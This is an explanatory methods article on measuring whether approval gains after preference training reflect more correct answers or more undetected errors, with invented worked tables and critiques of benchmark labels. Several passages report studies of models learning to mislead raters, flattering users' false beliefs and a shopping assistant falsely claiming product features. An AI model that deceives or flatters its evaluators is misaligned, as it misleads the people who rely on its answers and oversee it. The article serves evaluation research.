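# Splitting a rise in rater approval after preference training into more correct answers and more undetected errors

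## What approval, correctness and false positives measure

Preference training is the further training of a language model on human judgements of its answers. The most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers, called raters, usually approve more of them after this training. Part of that rise may come from questions the model now gets right, and part may come from wrong answers that raters now take for correct ones. The approval rate alone can't distinguish between these, so each answer needs both a rater's judgement and a separate check of whether it is correct.

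### How preference training works

Preference training starts with a model that already writes fluent text and, in most cases, has learned to follow instructions from examples that people wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the next step, in which raters see a question with two answers from the model and pick the one they prefer. Developers collect comparisons in large part because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

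Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, links the rewards r₁ and r₂ of two answers to the raters' choices:

P(raters prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's should win about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 2 higher should win about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The fitted model can then score millions of answers that no human will look at.

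In the last step, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that it produces high-reward answers more often. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters. Without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they depend on the same human choices. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning.

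Correctness influences this procedure only indirectly, to the extent that raters prefer correct answers and the reward model has learned that preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the environment in RLHF as "partly social" because the reward comes from human judgement or from a model trained to approximate it.

Training and evaluation also differ slightly. Raters in training usually compare two answers, whereas approval here is a rater's yes-or-no judgment of whether a single answer is correct. The raters who make these judgments may not be the ones who supplied the comparisons.

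### Why approval and correctness come apart

A rater with ten minutes to check a program may run a few simple inputs, see the right outputs and approve it, although it fails on an input the rater didn't try. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, write that developers want correct answers, but establishing correctness takes experts with no time limit. Developers instead collect verdicts from individual people in a hurry, who overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. They then train the model on an inexpensive automatic substitute for those verdicts, which inherits the same weaknesses. The paper's experiments are the best-known case of approval rising much faster than correctness, although Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'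 valid?* that bugs in the training setup may account for much of the effect.

Raters let some errors through for reasons that have little to do with how convincing the answer is. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked suggestions from an AI system. When they had to do the extra work of correcting every suggestion they marked as wrong, they made significantly fewer corrections and let more errors stand. Raters' judgements may also be less settled than the procedure assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. That experiment tested preferences rather than verdicts on correctness, so it does not provide an estimate of how many wrong answers raters approve.

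Optimisation can exploit raters' mistakes only if they follow a consistent pattern that the reward model can learn. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses one such pattern, a bias towards answers that agree with a user's false belief. In the idealised version of the training, the final model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer and a flattering wrong answer equally often, and the wrong one has a reward higher by 1. At β = 1, the split moves from 50/50 to about 73/27 in favour of the wrong answer.

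Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. For each question in which the user voiced a false belief or pushed back on the model's answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Selecting more strongly for reward increased agreement on those questions, but on the rest it reduced agreement and produced more truthful correction. The answers came from explicit instructions to agree or to correct, so the 30–40% figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The result does show that optimising for human preference can push a model towards the truth or away from it, depending on which kind of answer receives the higher reward on a given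 question.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on the customer's immediate satisfaction. The assistant could see a table of product features that the customer could not. During training, satisfaction rose while the customer's actual benefit (whether the purchase met the stated need, and at what price) fell sharply. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two products offered the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. A language model played both customer and rater during training, so this is evidence about what can happen when the evaluator cannot check a claim, but not about how readily human raters would be misled.

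### Two verdicts on every answer

To tell whether a training run produced more correct answers or more undetected errors, we need a second verdict on each answer, independent of the rater's. This verdict, called the gold label, is treated as ground truth and comes from an answer key, a test suite or experts without a time limit. Comparing the gold label with the rater's verdict gives a table with four cells.

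An invented example will serve to fill it in. A language model answers 1,000 questions before preference training and the same 1,000 questions afterwards. The model before training is the initial model, and the model after training is the trained model. A rater judges every answer, and every answer has a gold label. For the initial model the counts are these:

| Initial model | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
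|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by gold label | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong by gold label | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, c, is the share of all answers that are correct by the gold label, here 500 of 1,000, or 50%. The approval rate, A, is the share of all answers that the rater judges correct, here 60%.

Two more measures describe how the rater treats correct and wrong answers. The true-positive rate, s, is the share of correct answers that the rater approves, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, here 200 of 500, or 40%. Each of those 200 approved wrong answers is a false positive. (Wen and colleagues compute their false-positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, so their figure is not interchangeable with f.) In medicine, s is called sensitivity, and 1 − f, the share of wrong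 answers that the rater rejects, is called specificity.

The 200 wrong answers that the rater approved are the numerator of three figures that are easy to confuse. Dividing them by all 1,000 answers gives the undetected-error share, u, which is 20%. Dividing them by the 600 approved answers gives the error share among approved answers, u / A, which is 33.3%. Dividing them by the 500 wrong answers gives the false-positive rate, f, which is 40%. The false-positive rate measures how well the rater catches mistakes, while u / A is the more useful figure for someone who relies on approved answers and wonders how many of them are wrong.

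Finally, the rater error rate, E, is the share of all answers on which the rater's verdict differs from the gold label. The rater approved 200 wrong answers and rejected 100 correct ones, so E is 30%. Because E counts both kinds of mistake, a rater who is too lenient and one who is too strict can have the same E.

### How approval depends on the other rates

Every approved answer is either correct or wrong. The correct ones make up a share c of all answers, and the rater approves a share s of those, so approved correct answers are c·s of the total. The wrong ones make up 1 − c, the rater approves a share f of those, and approved wrong answers are (1 − c)·f, which is u. Adding the two gives

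A = c·s + (1 − c)·f

For the initial model this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, as it should be.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this relation the "classical misclassification relationship" and cites 1978 work by Rogan and Gladen, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The relation has come back into use because many researchers now let one language model grade another, and the grader makes mistakes much as a human rater does. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of a judge that approves everything. Then s and f are both 100%, and approval is 100% whatever the accuracy.

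Rearranging the formula as A = f + c·(s − f) shows that the effect of accuracy on approval depends on the gap between s and f, which measures how well the rater tells correct answers from wrong ones. For the initial model the gap is 40 points, so if s and f stayed the same, 10 more points of accuracy would add only 4 points of approval.

But s and f can also change, so approval can rise because accuracy, s or f rises. Suppose the initial model's approval rate went up from 60% to 70%. Accuracy could have risen from 50% to 75% while the rater behaved exactly as before. Or accuracy could have stayed at 50% while the rater came to recognise every correct answer, perhaps because the model explained them better, so that s rose from 80% to 100%. Or wrong answers could have become more persuasive, raising f from 40% to 60%, while accuracy and s stayed the same. Out of every 1,000 answers, the rater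 would approve 100 wrong ones in the first case, 200 in the second and 300 in the third.

Both s and f depend on the answers being graded as much as on the rater, so measuring them once for a given rater is not enough. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same automated judge grade two models on biology questions. The gap between s and f was about 0.38 for one model's answers and about 0.09 for the other's, so the judge could tell right from wrong moderately well for the first model and hardly at all for the second. In one of the subjects he tested, a comparison that assumed equal error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. His judges were language models and the two models they graded were unrelated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to human raters before and after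 preference training. But there is even less reason to assume fixed rates in that setting, because the training selects for whatever raters tend to approve.

### The same 1,000 questions after training

The trained model in the example produces these counts:

| Trained model | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by gold label | 546 | 104 | 650 |
| Wrong by gold label | 210 | 140 | 350 |
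| Total | 756 | 244 | 1,000 |

And here are the rates for both models side by side:

| Rate | Formula | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy | c | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| True-positive rate | s | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| False-positive rate | f | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Undetected-error share | u = (1 − c)·f | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Error share among approved answers | u / A | 33.3% | 27.8% |
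| Rater error rate | E = c·(1 − s) + (1 − c)·f | 30.0% | 31.4% |

All three terms have changed. Someone who had only the approval rates, and assumed that s and f were still the values measured on the initial model, would calculate the trained model's accuracy as c = (A − f) / (s − f) = (0.756 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.89. Its accuracy according to the gold labels is 65%, not 89%.

Even with every answer checked, the figures give mixed evidence on whether the trained model has improved and by how much. Accuracy rose by 15 points. The rater now approves 60% of wrong answers, up from 40%, and makes slightly more mistakes overall. Yet an approved answer from the trained model is less likely to be wrong than one from the initial model. One can account for the 15.6-point rise in approval using either counts of approved answers or changes in the rates.

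## Establishing which answers are correct

Both methods start from the four-cell tables, whose rows depend on the gold labels. A mistaken label puts an answer in the wrong row but leaves it in the right column, because the column records the rater's verdict. Bad labels therefore can't distort the approval rate, but they can distort accuracy, the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the undetected-error share. As a result, a study may measure a rise in approval correctly and still attribute it to the wrong cause.

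### Where gold labels come from

| Source | Cost | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Almost nothing per answer once the key exists | Right answers marked wrong; unsound solutions with a right final answer marked correct |
| Unit tests | Little to run, a lot to write well | Wrong programs pass weak tests; right programs fail over-specific ones |
| Untimed experts | Highest, often several specialists per item | No fixed direction; sometimes stricter than the question requires |
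| Model grader checked by people | Low per answer, plus expert labels for a sample | Missed errors, partly offset by false alarms |

A program can check whether a model's final answer matches an answer key, but this doesn't test the reasoning behind the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how models reached their answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that matched the key came from guessing, numerical search or another shortcut instead of a derivation. The key is still adequate if raters judge only the final answer, but if they judge whether the solution is sound, it counts some unsound solutions as correct. A rater who rightly rejects a lucky guess will then seem to have rejected a correct answer.

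Unit tests are small programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the results. Much of the evidence about them comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In each problem, the model has to write a patch, a change to the code that resolves a reported issue. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select those 500, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but serious faults remained.

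Experts with plenty of time also disagree with one another. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept various patches. The maintainers did not know the source of any patch. They accepted only about 68% of the 47 patches that were written by human programmers and that the projects had accepted years earlier. Some of that gap is due to taste in coding style, which is a good reason to ask experts about correctness separately from quality. Experts also make simple mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) compared their corrections of a mathematics benchmark with another team's on 100 shared questions, and found one where the other team's expert had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

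A model grader can flag nearly the same share of solutions as experts do and still disagree with them on many individual solutions. Ren and colleagues had PhD-level experts label 300 solutions. The experts classed 35.2% as shortcuts, and the model judge classed 32.4% that way. But the judge found only 61% of the experts' cases, so it must also have flagged about 17% of the solutions that the experts considered sound. Overall, it disagreed with the experts on about a quarter of the solutions. Because the four-cell table needs individual labels, comparing totals is not enough to check a grader.

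### Hiding the rater's verdict

Whoever sets the gold label should not see whether the rater approved the answer. Suppose the experts can see the verdicts, and this leads them to label 20 of the initial model's 200 approved wrong answers as correct. The table then shows 180 approved answers among 480 wrong ones, so the measured false-positive rate is 37.5% instead of 40%, and the model's measured accuracy is 52% instead of 50%. Experts who see a rejection may also find fault with a correct answer, which raises the measured true-positive rate. Both tendencies make the rater look more accurate.

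The labeller should not know which model wrote the answer either, since someone who expects the training to help or do harm could bias the comparison. METR's maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or an AI system. They did know that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made some of them more lenient. In OpenAI's later audit of a harder coding benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged each problem themselves before they saw the automated analysis.

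### How a faulty key inflates the false-positive rate

When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked incorrect. Raters approve most correct answers, so this one will probably count as a false positive.

Take a case separate from the running example, in which a strong model has 50 answers marked wrong. Of these, 40 are in fact right, and the rater approves 34 of them. The other 10 are really wrong, and the rater approves 5. The measured false-positive rate is 39 of 50, or 78%. The true rate is 5 of 10, or 50%. In general, if q is the share of answers marked wrong that are in fact right, and the rater approves a share s′ of those, then

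measured f = (1 − q)·f + q·s′

Here that is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.78.

The distortion is worse for the better model because it makes fewer real errors, while the number of faulty key entries stays the same. Suppose a weaker model answers the same questions, is also right on those 40, and makes 400 real errors, half of which the rater approves. Its measured rate is (34 + 200) / 440, or 53%. Someone comparing 53% with 78% would conclude that the better model's mistakes are much more persuasive, although the rater catches half of the real mistakes in both cases. Preference training that improves accuracy can therefore raise the measured rate even when wrong answers are no more convincing than before.

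Vendrow and colleagues estimated how large q can get. They took questions from fifteen popular benchmarks, gave them to several leading models, and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They then corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the average number of apparent errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so the benchmark itself accounted for 77% of them. If the rater approves 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, as above, the formula gives these measured rates:

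| Benchmark | Apparent errors due to the benchmark (q) | Measured f when the true f is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics (MMLU) | 5% | 52% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 48% | 67% |
| Simple arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 77% | 77% |

The last column is only approximate, because most of the faults were in the questions rather than the answer key. Of the 300 SVAMP questions, Vendrow and colleagues removed 27 as badly written and corrected the key for 3. An answer to a contradictory question isn't really right, so such questions should be left out of both models' tables. The count of faults is also a lower bound, because the method misses any bad question on which all the models agreed with the key.

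These were averages over models available in January 2025, and the strongest of them had an even higher q. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, made no errors on the cleaned SVAMP questions. For a model like that, the false-positive rate measured on the original benchmark would consist entirely of the rater's verdicts on right answers and on questions that had no good answer, so it would not measure how the rater judges wrong answers.

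In the running example, the false-positive rate rises from 40% to 60%. For a faulty answer key to explain the whole rise, about 159 of the trained model's 350 apparent errors would have to be correct, but almost none of the initial model's 500. This assumes that the true rate stayed at 40% and that raters approved 84% of the correct answers the key marked wrong. Such a large difference in the key's accuracy between the two models seems unlikely, but re-checking the approved answers would settle the question.

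### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Weak unit tests cause the opposite error. A wrong program that passes them counts as correct, so measured accuracy is too high. If the rater also approves the program, it is counted as an approved correct answer, and the undetected-error share is too low. The measured false-positive rate is probably too low as well, because it covers only the wrong programs that the tests caught, and a mistake that gets past a few simple tests is likely to get past a hurried rater who tries a few simple inputs.

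Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three coding tools that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also had a language model write tests to find inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the human fix, and 29.6% of patches did. A different behaviour can still be acceptable, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect, which inflates the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

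Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively in *SWE-ABS* and found more errors. They had a language model write tests for the parts of the code that each fix affects. The model then wrote plausible but faulty patches, and further tests to catch any that still passed. Of 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the strengthened ones, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One problem requires the program to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

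Tougher tests also introduce errors. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems and found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the human fix. They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 problems gives 15.2%, which seems the safer figure for anyone who doubts the corrections. The cost was a modest $4.98 for each problem whose tests they strengthened, but that does not appear to include paying the people who inspected the results.

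METR's maintainers would have turned down about half of the passing patches they reviewed, even after METR adjusted for how often they turned down patches written by humans. Half is a high estimate of the share that were incorrect, because the maintainers were judging whether to accept each patch, and some of those they would have turned down worked and had only poor style.

If one in five of the trained model's 650 "correct" answers in the running example were wrong, and the rater approved 84% of those as well, there would be about 109 more undetected errors. The undetected-error share would be about 32% instead of the 21% in the table. Error rates for SWE-bench patches may not apply to other programming tasks, but an effect of this size would be larger than any other change in the example.

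Tests on the same benchmark also fail correct programs. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. It found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. One set of tests imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a valid fix fails if it has no function of that name. These 138 problems were the most likely to be faulty, but even if the other 362 had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected, well above the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated.

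METR's evidence suggests the opposite. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly failed patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because a test that would reject some valid fix can still correctly fail a wrong patch. The four-cell table depends on whether the failed patches were correct, which is what METR checked, but 27 issues is a small sample.

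OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. Engineers judged 34.1% of the 731 problems broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% broken. The engineers identified weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of problems, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

### Re-checking the labels

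Re-checking should start with the answers that were marked wrong but that raters approved. Their count is the numerator of the false-positive rate, and a faulty answer key inflates it by marking correct answers wrong. But re-checking these answers alone can only lower the count of undetected errors, because it misses wrong programs that passed weak tests and so were marked correct.

The correct-but-rejected cell needs checking too. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted a false claim in source passages, had language models answer questions from the altered passages, and asked model judges to flag any factual error by comparing the answers with the originals. They call a flagged answer that appears sound a false positive, a term the running example uses for a wrong answer that a rater approved. A human reviewer examined 25 apparent false positives and confirmed none as a false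 alarm. In 22 of them the judge had found some other real error, 2 came from mistaken labels, and 1 was unclear. The labels recorded only whether the answer repeated the planted claim, while the judges were looking for errors of any kind. One person reviewed a deliberately selected set of cases, so the result doesn't show how common such mismatches are, but it does show that an apparent mistake by the rater may be a gap in the label.

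A re-check can proceed as follows:

1. Take every answer marked wrong but approved, and a random sample from each of the other three cells.
2. Shuffle them together, and hide the old label, the rater's verdict and the model's name. If the checkers received only approved wrong answers, they would know the verdict without seeing it.
3. Have experts without a time limit decide whether each answer is correct, with a second expert for disputed cases. (Answers that are neither right nor wrong need a rule of their own.)
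4. Multiply the mistakes found in each sample by the size of the cell divided by the size of the sample. This is the sampling weight.
5. Move that many answers to the other row, in the same column, and recompute the rates.
6. Do the same for the other model.

Suppose a re-check of the trained model's answers gave these invented results:

| Cell | Answers | Re-checked | Weight | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels |
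|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, approved | 210 | 210 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct, approved | 546 | 91 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Correct, rejected | 104 | 26 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong, rejected | 140 | 35 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Approved wrong answers fall from 210 to 192 (210 − 30 + 12), and rejected wrong answers fall from 140 to 136 (140 − 8 + 4). Accuracy rises from 65.0% to 67.2%, the false-positive rate falls from 60.0% to 58.5% (192 / 328), and the undetected-error share falls from 21.0% to 19.2%. The approval rate stays at 75.6%.

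Correcting only the approved wrong answers would have given an undetected-error share of 18.0%. Comparing either figure with the initial model's unchecked 20.0% would suggest that training had reduced undetected errors, whereas the original labels showed a small increase. Step 6 matters because the initial model's labels may contain similar mistakes.

The two mistakes found among the 91 sampled approved correct answers represent an estimated 12 in the full cell of 546, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate by 6. Finding none would not prove that the cell has no mistakes. By a common rule of thumb, which Selvam and Ghosh also use, zero mistakes in a random sample of n is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. For a sample of 91, that is 3.3%, or 18 of the 546 answers. The rest of the running example keeps its original counts, assuming a re-check has confirmed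 them.

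## Sorting refusals, hedges and partly correct answers

A two-row table has no row for an answer that makes no claim. If a model replies "I don't know" to a question that has an answer, the reply isn't correct, so it has to count as wrong. The false-positive rate then depends partly on how often the model declines to answer, which doesn't measure how well raters catch false claims.

### How refusals change the false-positive rate

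Suppose 100 of the initial model's 500 wrong answers are refusals, and raters approve none of them. The other 400 make wrong claims, and raters approve 200 of those. The false-positive rate on wrong claims is 200/400, or 50%, compared with 40% in the original table. If the trained model never refuses, its rate is still 60%. The rise is 10 points instead of 20, so half of the apparent rise came from counting refusals as errors.

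In general, if r is the share of "wrong" answers that are refusals, and raters approve a share a of those refusals, then

measured f = (1 − r)·(f on wrong claims) + r·a

For the initial model this is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40.

The two-row table can also understate the rise in approval of wrong claims. Suppose 60 of the 200 approvals went to refusals, perhaps because raters appreciated the honesty. That leaves 140 approvals for the 400 wrong claims, or 35%, so the rise to 60% is 25 points.

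Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one agreed answer each, and graded every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, because it left 35.0% unattempted. If unattempted questions were counted as wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have the higher error rate (71.1% against 61.8%), although it made far fewer false claims.

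*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) also found a wide spread in the share of questions left unattempted on a cleaned set of 1,000 of these questions, from 0.7% for OpenAI's o3 to 66.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Opus 4, about 80% of the replies that weren't correct were abstentions. If raters approved half of each model's false claims and none of its abstentions, a two-row table would show a false-positive rate of about 10% for Claude Opus 4 and 49% for o3. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the calculation shows how much the coding of abstentions alone can change the false-positive rate.

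### Whether preference training makes models abstain less

The example assumed that refusals disappear during training. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to measure how often models abstain on questions nobody could answer definitively, for instance because a key detail is missing or the premise is false. One test followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and direct preference optimisation (a form of preference training). The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, reduced abstention. Two models fine-tuned for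 reasoning also abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, report that reinforcement fine-tuning for reasoning could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. Mixing in 10% unanswerable mathematics problems restored much of the lost refusal behaviour with little loss of accuracy. Neither result is about training on human preferences, so if a model went through both kinds of training, researchers can't attribute a fall in refusals to the preference data alone.

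More direct evidence that reward models penalise hedging comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and scored them with five reward models. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the hedge was on the correct answer instead, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites an earlier finding that statements with weakening phrases received negative rewards, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) argues that RLHF can treat abstention as unhelpful. This fits with a 2024 study in *Nature*, which found that instruction-tuned models avoid fewer questions.

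Developers can also reward abstention directly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a separate reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that abstention on unanswerable questions rose during training, while refusals of answerable ones rose only modestly.

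Extra abstentions also come from questions the model would have answered correctly. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, tested several ways to make a vision-language model abstain. After ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, the model lost 140 previously correct answers on 5,626 answerable questions. A change in the refusal rate can therefore lower accuracy as well as change the false-positive rate. Whether refusals rise or fall depends on what the developers rewarded, so the results should include abstention rates for the model before and after preference training.

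### A table with four rows

To separate these cases, the table below adds a row for partly correct answers and a row for abstentions. It includes the initial model's 100 refusals. We also assume that 80 of the trained model's 650 correct answers contain a false detail, and that raters approve 70 of those 80.

| | Initial: approved | Initial: not approved | Trained: approved | Trained: not approved |
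|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 100 | 476 | 94 |
| Partly correct | 0 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong | 200 | 200 | 210 | 140 |
| Abstained | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 756 | 244 |

The approval rates are still 60.0% and 75.6%, because the new rows don't move any answer from one column to the other. These rules cover most replies to questions that have an answer:

| Reply | Row |
|---|---|
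| Refusal, "I don't know", or a request for more information | Abstained |
| Reply too vague to check | Abstained |
| Right answer with a hedge | Correct |
| Wrong answer with a hedge | Wrong |
| Several options, with one favoured | Whatever row the favoured option belongs in |
| Several options, with none favoured | Abstained |
| Refusal wording followed by an answer | Whatever row the answer belongs in, with a flag |
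| Right main answer with a false detail or a required part missing | Partly correct |
| Right final answer from unsound reasoning | Correct if raters judge only the final answer, otherwise partly correct |

If a question has no answer, abstaining is the right response and belongs in the first row.

A hedged wrong answer belongs in the same row as a confident one because preference training may raise approval by removing hedges from wrong answers, and the false-positive rate should reflect that. Suppose the initial model hedges 200 of its 400 wrong claims, and raters approve 40% of the hedged ones and 60% of the rest, or 50% overall. If training removes every hedge and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 60%. Coding the hedged answers as abstentions would hide this increase, because the rate would be 60% both before and after training.

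Wei and colleagues follow the same rule for hedges, but other researchers don't. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* reports that the evaluation of R-Tuning, a method that trains models to state whether they are sure, counts an answer followed by "I am unsure" as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also count replies as abstentions if they communicate uncertainty or answer only part of the question. By contrast, the grading instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) count even a random guess as an attempt. Because these definitions differ, an abstention rate from one source can't be substituted for a rate from another.

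The two versions of SimpleQA have different rules for answers that list alternatives. Under the original rules, "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie" counts as an incorrect answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. Haas and colleagues count a list as not attempted unless the model commits to one of the options. Neither version gives credit for multiple guesses, but the original rule would add uncommitted lists to the denominator of the false-positive rate. A reply that asserts two answers together when only one is right makes a false claim, so it shouldn't count as an abstention.

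Some graders have no separate category for abstentions. *Composition Collapse* (2026) counts abstentions on facts the model could have learned as incorrect, along with incomplete answers. This rule is reasonable for measuring a model's factual knowledge, but using it here would recreate the problem with the 100 refusals.

Replies that use refusal wording but then give an answer need a flag because they can become common after training. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied questions about images that didn't contain enough evidence to answer them. Supervised and preference-based training increased refusals, but some of the resulting replies declined and then attempted an answer. The researchers recorded these mixed replies separately from the main label, so readers can check whether they affect the result.

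Language models can do most of this sorting. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), two model graders agreed on whether the model had abstained in 97.5% of replies. A simpler program looked for accepted answers and for abstention in the first sentence. On 60 replies where it disagreed with the main model grader, human-checked labels matched the grader 86.7% of the time and the program 10.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge was less accurate, at 88% on a sample they labelled by hand.

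Soft refusals are hard to sort. Haas and colleagues graded each reply ten times and read the ones whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The model replied that he had been there a very long time but that the show never gives an exact number. The correct answer was 7, so the reply both declined to give a number and made a false claim about the show. Cases like this should go to a second person who can't see the rater's verdict.

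### What it means to approve a refusal

The approval rate counts answers that raters judge correct, but a refusal makes no claim that could be correct. One rater may reject it because it leaves the question unanswered, while another may approve it because it contains nothing false or because declining seemed sensible. Unless the instructions say how to judge refusals, whether one counts as approved depends on how the rater interprets the task.

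The cleanest solution is to tell raters to approve an answer only if they judge it correct. Refusals then don't count as approved, and raters can judge in a second question whether declining was reasonable. If raters have already given their verdicts, approved refusals should stay in the abstained row and out of the undetected-error share, because they didn't give anyone a false answer. In the case where 60 approvals went to refusals, this lowers the undetected-error share from 20% to 14%.

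*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that forced ratings hide raters' uncertainty and recommends an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option. These verdicts need their own column instead of a row because the rater, not the model, is abstaining.

The abstained row needs particular care when the raters are automated. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges both favoured vague answers more than people did, so an automated rater may approve non-answers that a person would reject.

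### Strict and lenient coding of partly correct answers

Partly correct answers still have to go somewhere when we calculate a single false-positive rate. Strict coding counts them as wrong, and lenient coding counts them as correct. For the trained model, with its 80 partly correct answers, the results are:

| Trained model | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.0% | 65.0% |
| False-positive rate | 280/430 = 65.1% | 210/350 = 60.0% |
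| Undetected-error share | 28.0% | 21.0% |
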